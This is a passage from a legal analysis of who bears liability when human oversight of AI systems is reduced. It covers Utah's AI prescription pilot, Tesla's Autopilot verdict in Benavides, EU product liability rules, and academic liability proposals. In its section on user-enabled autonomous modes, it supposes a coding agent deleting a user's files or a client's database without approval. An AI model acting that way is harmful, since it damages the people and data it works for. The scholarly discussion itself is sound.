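In the other 28% of cases, the system referred the patient to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would help some patients, but the tuned system would no longer be the one the doctors had tested. TechTarget quotes the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello's warning about "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a tool after it has been adopted, and the changes get less scrutiny than the tool initially received.

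The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement late, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme. The state refused, mainly because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good answer to concerns about the danger in April, but a weaker one to concerns about the later phases, which were the board's main concern. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

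### Who would pay for a mistake in Utah

The agreement protects Doctronic from certain licensing rules, but injured patients keep all their legal remedies, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the two state offices that signed. The agreement isn't a state endorsement, so the company couldn't defend a negligence claim merely by showing that Utah had allowed the programme. Following the agreed phases would still be useful evidence that the company took care, and skipping one would be strong evidence that it didn't.

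A licensed doctor's name appears on every renewal, even in the phases where no doctor sees it first. The state describes this doctor as accountable, but its licensing division promises in the agreement not to discipline doctors who only lend their name, relying on the system, and have no direct contact with the patient. The patient could still sue the doctor. This looks rather like Elish's moral crumple zone, because the doctor's name is on a prescription the doctor had no chance to stop.

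The FAQ states that every company must carry malpractice cover that includes AI-related risks or insure itself. The closest requirement in the October 2025 agreement is that Doctronic have the financial resources to use the technology responsibly. A self-insured company can pay a large claim only if it has the money, so which option Doctronic chose matters to patients with large claims. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted in March that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. According to the FAQ, companies in the programme may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

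About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, although outside testers who attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities. After seven months, the programme was still in phase 1. Its first term ran until October 2026. The FAQ says the office decides on any extension, but it does not record one. That month, Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reported that the state had approved three more pilots that could eventually run without human review.

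### When a car no longer needs its driver to watch

Utah's thresholds apply to a service that patients choose each time they need a renewal. Tesla wants to similarly reduce oversight of cars that people already own. Since 2016, it has promised that software would eventually let its customers' cars drive themselves. An update that removes the need for supervision could arrive overnight.

In Britain, the update alone would change nothing for the owner in the driving seat. The law changes only once the Automated Vehicles Act is fully in force and the government has authorised the car:

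| | Before the update | After the update, without authorisation | After the update, with authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the owner watch the road? | Yes | Yes | No, but they must be able to respond to a demand to take over |
| Who is responsible if the car runs a red light? | The owner, as driver | The owner, as driver | The company behind the system; the owner is immune |
| What must a pedestrian prove to be paid? | That the owner was careless, or that the car was defective | The same | That the car caused the accident while driving itself |

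The owner also takes on new duties. Under the 2018 statute on automated vehicles, an insurer may refuse to cover the owner's own injuries if the accident happened because the owner failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

In the United States, the rules vary by state. California requires the manufacturer to have a permit before members of the public can use a self-driving car. Texas holds the owner of the driving system responsible for traffic violations, but it isn't clear who that owner is when a customer buys the car and only licenses the software.

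For a negligence claim, the owner's main duty would change from watching the road to using the system only where it is meant to work, keeping the sensors clean and installing updates. If the car failed to brake for a child the day before the update, the family might have a good claim against an inattentive owner, but the day after, they would mostly have to rely on a claim against Tesla.

A company can also relax its own monitoring of drivers while the law still requires them to watch. In December 2025, Elon Musk said that a new version of FSD would let drivers text, depending on the traffic, although texting at the wheel is illegal in most US states. A driver who texted and hit somebody would still be careless, but the victim could also accuse Tesla of encouraging the texting.

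Justifying an end to supervision would take far more data than a clinic could collect. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles on American roads, so by the rule of three, a fleet would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Supervised miles are poor evidence of how safe the cars would be without supervision, because human drivers prevented some crashes. Results from new cars may also not apply to old ones. Musk conceded in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace the computers in many older cars whose owners had bought FSD.

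### Defects that arrive after the sale

Previously, manufacturers could defend a product claim by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. The 2024 Product Liability Directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update, or a substantial modification, provided the cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through somebody else. If a developer can change a system remotely, this control may last as long as the system is in use.

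The court then considers what safety people could expect when the product left the manufacturer's control, which may be years after the sale. The directive doesn't itself require manufacturers to supply updates. Its recitals indicate that a manufacturer that supplies a safety update isn't liable when the owner fails to install it.

Some changes are large enough to count as a "substantial modification". Product safety law for the particular sector may define the threshold. If it doesn't, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. This has two important consequences:

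- A company that makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies the product or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer itself. It is strictly liable unless the defect lies in a part that the change didn't affect.
- The usual ten-year limit on claims starts again for the modified product.

An update that turns a supervised car into an unsupervised one clearly changes its performance and risks. It is less clear whether the change was unforeseen, since Tesla advertised it from the start. If the update counts as a substantial modification, then under the recitals the car counts as newly placed on the market on the day of the update. A claimant could then argue that the new directive applies to a car sold in 2024 and updated in 2027, although no court has decided this.

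The EU AI Act has a similar rule for regulatory duties. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the intended purpose. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements, so a deployer that writes its own program to click "approve" could become the provider, with all the provider's design and documentation duties. It probably wouldn't if it only selected an automatic mode that the original provider had built and assessed.

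According to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, issuing updates may create a duty of care in England, where the directive doesn't apply. English courts are reluctant to hold people liable for failing to prevent harm, but users rely on a developer that keeps changing its product. Even a manufacturer that has sold a product outright can be negligent if it does too little afterwards. In *Walton v British Leyland* (1978), the carmaker knew that wheels were coming off some of its cars but didn't recall them, and the court held it liable to the people injured in one. A software developer can often reach every user within hours, which makes inaction harder to excuse.

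### When the user switches on the autonomous mode

Sometimes the user is the one who reduces oversight. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, has an option called "dangerously skip permissions" that lets it edit files and run commands without asking. A developer will argue that anyone who chose this option accepted the risk. The user will reply that the developer built the option knowing people would use it.

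Liability depends heavily on who suffered the harm. If a freelance programmer turns on the option and the agent deletes the programmer's own files, the warning in the option's name strongly supports the developer's defense. If the agent deletes a client's database, the programmer's choice can't waive the client's claim, because the client never accepted the risk. The programmer may also be at fault for running the agent where it could reach the database.

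Even between user and developer, a waiver has limits. To accept a risk, a person generally has to know what it is, and a user warned only that "this may be dangerous" doesn't know that the agent sometimes deletes backups. The developer sees failures across all its users, while each user sees only their own, so a developer that knows about a specific failure and doesn't disclose it will find it hard to rely on the user's consent. A court should also ask why the user turned the approvals off. If the system asked for permission every few seconds, even for harmless steps, its design pushed users towards the unsupervised mode.

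The law often disregards waivers of liability for physical injury. English law doesn't let a business exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a patient had to sign a release to enter a hospital, and California's highest court refused to enforce it, partly because someone who needs treatment has little power to bargain. A Utah patient who agrees to let an AI system handle a renewal has consented to the method, but this can hardly be read as consent to careless treatment.

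The user's choice can still defeat a claim if it was the real cause of the harm. Under Britain's 2018 statute, the insurer doesn't have to compensate a person in charge of an automated vehicle for an accident that was wholly due to their negligence in letting it drive itself when this wasn't appropriate. Under the EU directive, courts consider the "reasonably foreseeable use" of a product when deciding whether it was defective. Turning on a mode from the main menu is a foreseeable use by an ordinary user, but disabling several safeguards with a tool from the internet may not be.

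### The clinic's decisions in April and October

Of the clinic's two changes, only the one in April could have caused the wrong renewal on 28 September, because the other came afterwards.

By April, the clinic had much better evidence than a run of 250 reviews. At 300 renewals a day, the pharmacist would have approved or refused about 18,000 between January and March. If the pharmacist had refused 18 of them because of a mistake, or one in 1,000, the clinic could expect about 38 wrong renewals among the 37,500 due from April to September. If the pharmacist had other work for half the day and could check only 80%, seven or eight of the wrong renewals would go out unseen, even if the pharmacist caught all the others. A manager who had these figures and still let every medicine go out after an hour could hardly call the injury unforeseeable. Never having looked at the figures would not help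 the manager, because a reasonable clinic would have looked.

The April decision would be easier to defend if the clinic had kept requiring approval for dangerous medicines, or had set the system to hold renewals whenever the queue grew too long for one person to check. The patient would also have to show that the pharmacist would probably have refused this renewal under the March arrangement. The refusals from January to March are useful evidence on that point, especially if one of them involved the same kind of mistake.

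The developer may share the fault. If it sold the one-hour release as safe without testing how many renewals a pharmacist could check in an hour, the patient can accuse it of careless design. If an update made the release automatic by default, the developer took part in the decision to reduce oversight. But if the clinic wrote its own program to bypass the approval step, a court in an EU country might treat the clinic as a manufacturer.

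The October decision looks worse on the earlier figures, where a check costs $1 and prevents an expected loss of $5. Checking a 5% sample was also a slow way to discover problems. If the system made one mistake in 1,000 renewals, it would issue about seven wrong renewals in a month of 22 working days. The clinic would check only 330 renewals in that month, and the chance that these included at least one of the seven would be about 28%.

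None of this helps a patient whose renewal went out in September, unless the October change also ended a review that would have found the mistake before the 10th. For instance, if the pharmacist used to check recent renewals each week and stopped on 1 October, the patient could argue that one more review would have led to a warning in time. The patient's lawyer should ask for the minutes of the October meeting in any case, because they may show what the clinic knew in September about the system's mistakes.

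## Dividing the damages among those liable

If the patient proves that the developer, the clinic and the pharmacist were all at fault, the court has to divide the $1,000,000 among them. Suppose it assigns 50% to the developer for a design that treated silence as approval, 40% to the clinic for its decision in April, and 10% to the pharmacist for not opening the renewal. These shares determine how much of the loss each defendant should bear in the end, but countries and American states differ on whether the patient can collect the full amount from one of them.

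### How courts set the shares

Courts have no formula for comparative fault. They generally consider how careless each party was and how much that carelessness contributed to the harm, and judges can disagree widely about the same facts. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a driver who was going too fast hit a 13-year-old girl who had stepped out from behind her school minibus. The trial judge put 90% of the responsibility on the girl, the Scottish appeal court 70%, and the UK Supreme Court 50%.

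The victim's own share of the fault reduces the damages. If the patient had ignored a clear warning on the packet and the court assigned them 20% of the fault, the award would fall to $800,000. Most American states also deny any compensation to a claimant whose share is about half or more, and a few still deny it to a claimant who was negligent at all. Courts should be wary of arguments that the victim was at fault in cases about oversight, because a clinic that has stopped checking prescriptions would in effect be claiming that the patient should have checked them.

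Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage, so the patient bears the risk that one of them can't pay. Joint and several liability puts that risk on the other defendants, because the patient may collect the whole loss from any of them. This can be hard on a defendant with a small share of the responsibility, but several liability leaves any unpaid part of the loss with the patient, who may have no responsibility for it.

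English courts use joint and several liability when several parties cause the same indivisible injury. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies the same rule to manufacturers and other businesses liable under it, and doesn't let them pay the victim less because a third party also contributed. In an EU country, the developer of a defective system would therefore owe the patient the full $1,000,000 even if the pharmacist should have caught the mistake. American states differ, and some apply joint and several liability only to defendants whose share of the fault is above a certain percentage.

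A defendant that has paid more than its share can claim the excess from the others through what lawyers call a contribution claim. If the developer paid the patient $1,000,000, it could claim $500,000 from the clinic and the pharmacist together. The patient does not have to wait for the defendants to settle their percentages before being paid.

The effect of a settlement on the other defendants varies by state. Suppose the developer settles with the patient for $300,000 before the trial. Some states deduct that sum from the loss, so the remaining defendants owe $700,000. Others deduct the developer's 50% share, so the remaining defendants owe $500,000 and the patient receives $800,000 in total.

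### *Benavides v. Tesla*: the crash

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the best-known case in which a jury divided fault between a human overseer and a manufacturer. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts both sides accepted before trial.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was on. It limited the car to 45 mph on this kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and travelling at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

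Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so the stated oversight was human-on-the-loop. As in the Katy crash, the driver overrode part of the system while it was engaged. McGee overrode its speed limit by pressing the accelerator, but the car kept steering. About 66 seconds before the impact, the display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. The car then detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency brakes.

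McGee admitted that watching for stop signs was his job, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed. But he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

In three months, Autopilot had locked the driver out 23 times for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and switch it on again. On the last journey, he had already been locked out once and was one warning away from a second lockout. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

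### Why the case against Tesla went to trial

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of several failures:

- It let drivers use Autopilot on roads like this one, although its manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads.
- It checked attention through the force on the steering wheel, so a driver could keep a hand on the wheel while looking at the floor.
- The car didn't brake or sound an alarm for hazards it had detected.
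- Tesla's warnings were inadequate, and the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim over Tesla's marketing because the two victims had never relied on anything Tesla said. Tesla's public statements still mattered as evidence of what drivers expected from the car and of how recklessly the company had behaved. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, identifies the statements as one of the two main issues at trial. Their link to McGee was weaker, as he had probably watched videos about the car online but said that Elon Musk's claims had not influenced his decision to buy it.

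Causation was the hardest part for the plaintiffs. Their own experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot. Judge Bloom replied that an injury can have several causes, and that the plaintiffs only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor. A jury could conclude that McGee would have paid more attention if Tesla had kept Autopilot off that road or monitored him better. This also weakens Tesla's argument that no car sold in 2019 could have stopped in time, because an attentive McGee could have braked himself.

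### From 33% of the fault to $243 million

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the loss suffered by Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025), and Angulo's loss at $70 million, according to Tesla's motion to overturn the verdict (2025).

| $ million | Benavides Leon's parents | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory loss | 59.00 | 70.00 | 129.00 |
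| McGee's share (67%) | 39.53 | 46.90 | 86.43 |
| Tesla's share (33%) | 19.47 | 23.10 | 42.57 |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | 200.00 |
| Total owed by Tesla | | | 242.57 |

Florida uses several liability for such claims, which means each defendant owes only its own share, so Tesla doesn't owe McGee's $86 million. According to Insurance Journal, McGee had settled with the victims before the trial, so they receive from him only what the settlement provided. Few drivers could pay $86 million, and Florida doesn't generally require them to insure against injuring other people. The jury did not divide the $200 million in punitive damages, because these punish a defendant for its own conduct.

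Tesla could have paid much less. Electrek (2026) reported that it had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million.

It also mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver with 67% of the fault would recover nothing. Since March 2023, Florida itself has barred claimants with more than half the fault from recovering damages. A manufacturer can therefore owe millions if a defect causes the car to hit a pedestrian, but nothing if the same defect kills the driver who was supposed to be watching.

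### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August, and there appears to have been no decision by early December.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which other business groups joined, argues that the car was not defective because location limits, camera monitoring and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane were not standard in 2019, so ordinary buyers would not have expected them. It adds that braking for objects beside the road could cause false stops and rear-end collisions.

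This argument is stronger for braking than for location limits. The plaintiffs' experts testified that Cadillac already prevented drivers from using its Super Cruise system on unsuitable roads, and the NTSB had recommended such limits in 2017.

The brief also argues that Tesla had no duty to warn of an obvious danger. Looking for a phone while driving at 62 mph is obviously dangerous, but the plaintiffs' complaint was closer to a less obvious danger, that a car can detect a stop sign and drive through it without sounding an alert.

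The business groups warn that the verdict will discourage safety features, since Tesla might have avoided liability by offering no driver assistance. That concern is reasonable when juries judge old designs with hindsight. But Tesla could also have reduced its risk by limiting Autopilot to the roads recommended in its manual.

The punitive award is more vulnerable. Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and for car manufacturers its courts have required recklessness equivalent to manslaughter. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeal court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, partly because the system met industry standards. Judge Bloom distinguished that case because the *Benavides* plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF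 Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That argument is less persuasive, because a company can be reckless and still have contributed less to a crash than the driver.

The parties also disagree about the maximum punitive damages, if any are available. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Judge Bloom used the full loss of $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million. Tesla's supporters use Tesla's share of $42.57 million, which gives $127.71 million. They rely on *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023), where Florida's Supreme Court compared the punitive award with the tobacco company's 50% share of the loss rather than the whole. They also argue that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to roughly the amount of Tesla's share.

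| Possible outcome on appeal | Tesla would owe |
|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages of three times Tesla's share | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | Nothing |

The court could also order a new trial. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least apply the lower cap.

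### What one verdict can show

*Benavides* shows that a human's legal duty to watch doesn't automatically clear the manufacturer of liability. McGee knew he had that duty and broke it, and the jury still held Tesla partly liable. His duty helps explain why the jury gave him most of the fault, but it didn't settle whether Tesla had made his inattention more likely.

The 33% share is not a reliable guide to what a manufacturer would usually bear in a supervised crash. The percentages don't show which defect persuaded the jury or how much each one counted. The evidence was also unusual, including 23 recorded lockouts and years of bold public claims by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla complains that evidence about Musk, other accidents and its handling of the crash data inflamed the jury. Electrek reports that the judge later sanctioned the company for "willful" violations over that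 data.

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes an earlier Autopilot trial over a fatal crash. The driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla.

Many cases never produce a verdict. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that Tesla settled another claim over an Autopilot death in September 2026. A Model S had hit a fire engine blocking a Californian motorway, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms are confidential. If Tesla settles the cases it expects to lose, the remaining verdicts will make its position look stronger than it is, though a rare huge verdict can make it look weaker.

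### Britain's rule that the insurer pays first

Tesla was still contesting the compensation seven years after the 2019 crash in Key Largo. Britain has tried to spare the victims of self-driving cars such a delay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* explains that the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first and argue about responsibility afterwards.

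Suppose a self-driving car hits a motorcyclist, who loses £400,000. The claim proceeds as follows:

1. The motorcyclist proves that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.
2. The insurer pays £400,000, or £300,000 if the motorcyclist was 25% at fault.
3. The insurer claims the money from anyone who would have been liable to the motorcyclist, such as the manufacturer.
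4. If nobody else was liable, the insurer bears the loss and presumably recovers it through premiums.

The oversight stage can still matter at the first step, because if a human had taken over before the accident, the motorcyclist might need to prove that the human drove carelessly. However, the same insurer will usually cover the car in both modes, so it gains less from arguing about who was in control. The Act also covers accidents that the automated vehicle only partly caused, which helps the motorcyclist if the car swerves and the driver grabs the wheel a second too late.

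Evidence of the handover matters again when the insurer tries to recover what it paid. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the user-in-charge's immunity as also covering loss and damage, but section 47 of the 2024 Act mentions only offences. An insurer could therefore still try to recover from a user who carelessly ignored a demand to take over.

The scheme would not cover a car like McGee's, which needed constant supervision. A British bystander in the same position could instead claim the whole loss from the driver's insurer, because drivers must have unlimited cover for injuries to others and liability is joint and several. The insurer, rather than the victim, would then decide whether to pursue Tesla for a contribution.

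The 2018 scheme is largely untested, because the government has not yet authorised a self-driving car under the 2024 Act. It also depends on compulsory insurance, so it doesn't help the clinic's patient.

### Indemnities and caps

The clinic and the developer can change the final division of the loss by contract. Suppose the clinic has agreed to indemnify the developer against all claims arising from the use of the system. The patient can still collect from the developer, but the developer can then recover the money from the clinic, even though the court assigned the developer 50% of the fault. Courts tend to read such clauses narrowly when the protected party was itself negligent, and often require clear wording to cover that negligence.

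A contract may also make the indemnity depend on oversight. For example, the developer might promise to cover claims caused by software errors only while a pharmacist approves each renewal. The clinic would then have lost that protection in April, and possibly no one would have noticed, because the manager who changed the setting may never have read the contract.

A cap on the developer's liability to the clinic can make the division of damages depend on whom the patient sues. Suppose liability is joint and several, the clinic is responsible for the pharmacist's share, and the contract caps the total the developer owes the clinic, including contribution, at $60,000.

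| The patient collects $1,000,000 from | Contribution claim | Developer's final cost | Clinic's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $500,000 from the clinic | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| The clinic | $60,000 from the developer | $60,000 | $940,000 |

The patient receives the same amount whichever company bears the loss. A clinic that accepts such a cap should therefore at least be insured for the whole loss.

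### Who pays the clinic's $1,000,000

The clinic employed the pharmacist, and reviewing renewals was part of the job, so the clinic is vicariously liable for the pharmacist's 10% as well as its own 40%. The patient can't collect the 10% twice. If the pharmacist were self-employed, the clinic would usually owe only its own 40% under several liability.

These are the final costs once the defendants have settled their contribution claims, assuming that the contract has no cap or indemnity and that an employer doesn't reclaim its employee's share.

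| Rule and circumstances | Developer | Clinic | Pharmacist | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, everyone can pay, pharmacist employed | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Either rule, everyone can pay, pharmacist self-employed | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Several liability, developer insolvent, pharmacist employed | $0 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several liability, developer insolvent, pharmacist employed | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
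| Joint and several liability, developer insolvent, pharmacist self-employed | $0 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |

In the last row, the court divides the developer's missing $500,000 between the clinic and the pharmacist in the ratio of their fault, four to one.

The choice between the two rules hardly matters to the patient if everyone liable can pay, but it makes a $500,000 difference if the developer is insolvent and uninsured. Insolvency is a realistic danger with AI systems because a small developer can sell software to hundreds of clinics, and the same mistake may injure patients at many of them.

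In a state with a threshold for joint and several liability, the amount a defendant owes could depend on a single percentage point of fault. Texas generally makes a defendant jointly and severally liable only if its share is greater than 50%. If the court adds the pharmacist's share to the clinic's, the clinic has exactly 50% and owes $500,000. At 51% it would owe the full $1,000,000, although no judge or jury can measure fault that precisely.

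Joint and several liability could in theory also ruin the pharmacist, because the patient could sue the pharmacist for the full $1,000,000 despite the pharmacist being only 10% at fault. Patients normally sue the employer instead, because it has more money or better insurance. The employer might then try to recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver had carelessly injured his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father, then sued the son in the company's name and recovered the money. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or committed wilful misconduct. A pharmacist elsewhere may want to check whether the clinic's policy gives similar protection.

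## Proposed rules that tie liability to oversight

The 50%, 40% and 10% shares in the clinic example reflect one court's view of who was careless, and another court could reasonably choose different shares. Scholars and lawmakers have proposed rules that would make such results easier to predict. Most would base liability on what people could oversee or control, though one would compensate the victim regardless of oversight.

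### An autonomy ladder for AI agents

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that the think tank published in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents. Liability moves from the user to the developer as the level rises:

| Level | How the agent works | Who is mainly liable |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | It performs narrow tasks under substantial oversight | The user |
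| 3–4 | It makes more advanced decisions | Liability moves from the user towards the developer |
| 5 | It decides and acts with minimal human intervention | The developer, possibly without proof of fault |

The "user" can be an organisation such as the clinic. The "developer" means everyone who builds the underlying model or the software around it. Interface would often hold these companies jointly responsible, so that the victim doesn't have to find out which of them made the mistake.

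The main reason for the ladder is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm. Interface takes this idea from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. Interface also expects the ladder to improve design, because developers who face a higher standard at Level 5 may prefer to sell a Level 3 or 4 agent that asks for approval before it spends money.

But if users are liable for less as the agent becomes more autonomous, they have less reason to be careful about which agent they deploy. Interface raises this problem and answers that neither side should be "fully off the hook", because users must still take care in choosing and deploying an agent. That is sensible, but it changes the proposal. If a careless user can be liable at every level of autonomy, the level no longer determines who pays and only helps a court work out what reasonable care required of each party.

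The levels would also be difficult to apply. They depend on how general the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside tools it can reach. The clinic's system has one narrow task, which suggests a low level, but in October it acted without anyone checking its actions, which suggests a high one. Interface also gives two accounts of who is responsible at Level 3. It writes in its summary that responsibility has already begun to move to the developer at that level, but later describes the user as still "in charge".

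British car law mostly avoids disputes over a vehicle's level of autonomy, because the government has to authorise the vehicle before its user can stop watching the road. Interface acknowledges that no such regime exists for AI agents and that measuring their autonomy is still an open research question. The two sides in a liability case would therefore argue about the agent's level of autonomy after the harm had happened.

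### Liability follows control

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group set up by the European Commission, based liability on who controls the risk rather than on levels of oversight. Pinsent Masons report that the group recommended strict liability for technology that operates in non-private environments and may cause significant harm. The person who controls the risk and benefits from the operation would be liable.

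The group distinguished two such people. The "frontend operator", like the clinic, primarily decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it. The "backend operator", like a developer that hosts and updates the system, continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support. If there are both, the group would hold the one with more control over the risk strictly liable.

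A year later, the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) adopted the same distinction but proposed making both operators jointly and severally liable to the victim. They would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. Parliament passed the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution called on the Commission to propose a regulation but did not itself create law.

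Under the resolution, liability would be strict only for high-risk systems that act autonomously. An annex would list all of these systems, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months. For other systems, liability would depend on fault. According to Mondaq, an operator could avoid liability by showing that it had exercised due diligence, or that someone had activated the system without the operator's knowledge despite reasonable precautions. Both operators of a high-risk system would have to carry insurance.

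The Parliament compares an operator to the owner of a car. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has no contract with anyone involved and can't easily prove what went wrong in the software, but can usually find out whose robot it was.

Control is hard to measure. The clinic decided how long the pharmacist had to object, while the developer decided how the system read a patient's record, and there is no common unit for comparing the two. The range of technologies makes a general answer even harder. Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) criticised the expert group's report partly for covering too diverse a set of applications.

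The Parliament's version works better here than the expert group's because the patient collects compensation first and the two companies argue about control afterwards. Under the group's rule, the patient might have to establish who had more control before knowing whom to sue.

Both versions also protect the pharmacist, who had some control over the risk but probably isn't an operator. The pharmacist only worked at the clinic, which decided to use the system and gained from it.

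### Tschider: design as if nobody will be watching

Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that companies sometimes put a person in the loop as a "liability shield". The humans outside the loop are the people who design, test and review a system. Tschider counts anyone who supervises a system while it runs as a human in the loop, so the term includes what engineers call human-on-the-loop.

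In one of Tschider's examples, a factory licenses AI to run its robots. The contract shields the AI company by making the factory responsible for claims that result from not following the manual. If the manual requires a worker to supervise the robots and intervene, almost any accident counts as the worker's failure. The AI company then has little reason to find out whether a worker could have intervened in time.

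Tschider would therefore have an American statute require developers to build AI to a safety standard that assumes no human is available to supervise it. A developer could overcome this assumption by proving that it had designed the system properly for human use. The person and the machine would need different tasks, each would need information about what the other was doing, and the person would need a way to recognise dangerous malfunctions. Responsibility would then depend on each party's role:

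- Developers would be liable for harm that results from breaching the statutory standard. They would have to keep their design documents, including rejected designs, for at least ten years.
- Organisations that license AI would have to assess its risks and would be responsible for those they knowingly accepted. An organisation that skipped the assessment would accept all of them.
- Individual users would not be liable for negligence, only for reckless or intentional conduct.

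Courts would also refuse to enforce contract terms that shift liability to an individual. A term that shifts it to a sophisticated organisation could still be valid, so the clinic might remain bound by an indemnity it had given the developer.

Exempting careless users is the most questionable part of Tschider's rule. Under it, the victims in *Benavides* could have recovered McGee's 67% share from him only if a court considered it reckless to reach for a phone at 62 mph. The exemption also gives users less reason to pay attention. Tschider responds that people can't effectively supervise technology they don't understand, and that recklessness would still cover, for example, a driver who does nothing about major faults a car has shown over time.

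Another objection is that some useful tools are safe only because a person checks them. A program that drafts discharge letters for a doctor may be cheap and helpful even though nobody would want it to send them unread. Tschider can reply that the developer may rely on the doctor as long as it can show that the doctor is able to check the letters properly.

Tschider's proposal makes defective design claims easier by relaxing the claimant's duty to show that a better design was available, but it does not impose strict liability. Tschider also calls for new legislation and preferably a new federal agency, but concedes that this may be politically impossible. In that case, courts could adopt the product liability part without the rest.

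### The employer's duty to organise the decision

Mayrhofer's proposal in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (2025) builds on existing German negligence law and requires no new statute. Mayrhofer uses "enterprise liability" to mean a company's liability for its own carelessness in combining people and AI, although the term often means liability without fault. The analysis covers systems whose output a human can accept or reject before it causes damage.

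German courts require a company to take precautions that are "possible" and "reasonable". Mayrhofer uses psychological research to work out which precautions are possible. In one experiment, physicians made diagnoses from radiological data. About 77% of the diagnoses were correct without AI advice, but only about 55% were correct when the advice was wrong. In another experiment, people matched items of equal length, an easy task that they got right about 98% of the time on their own. They still followed wrong advice in about 27% of the tasks when they thought it came from an AI, compared with 19% when they thought it came from people.

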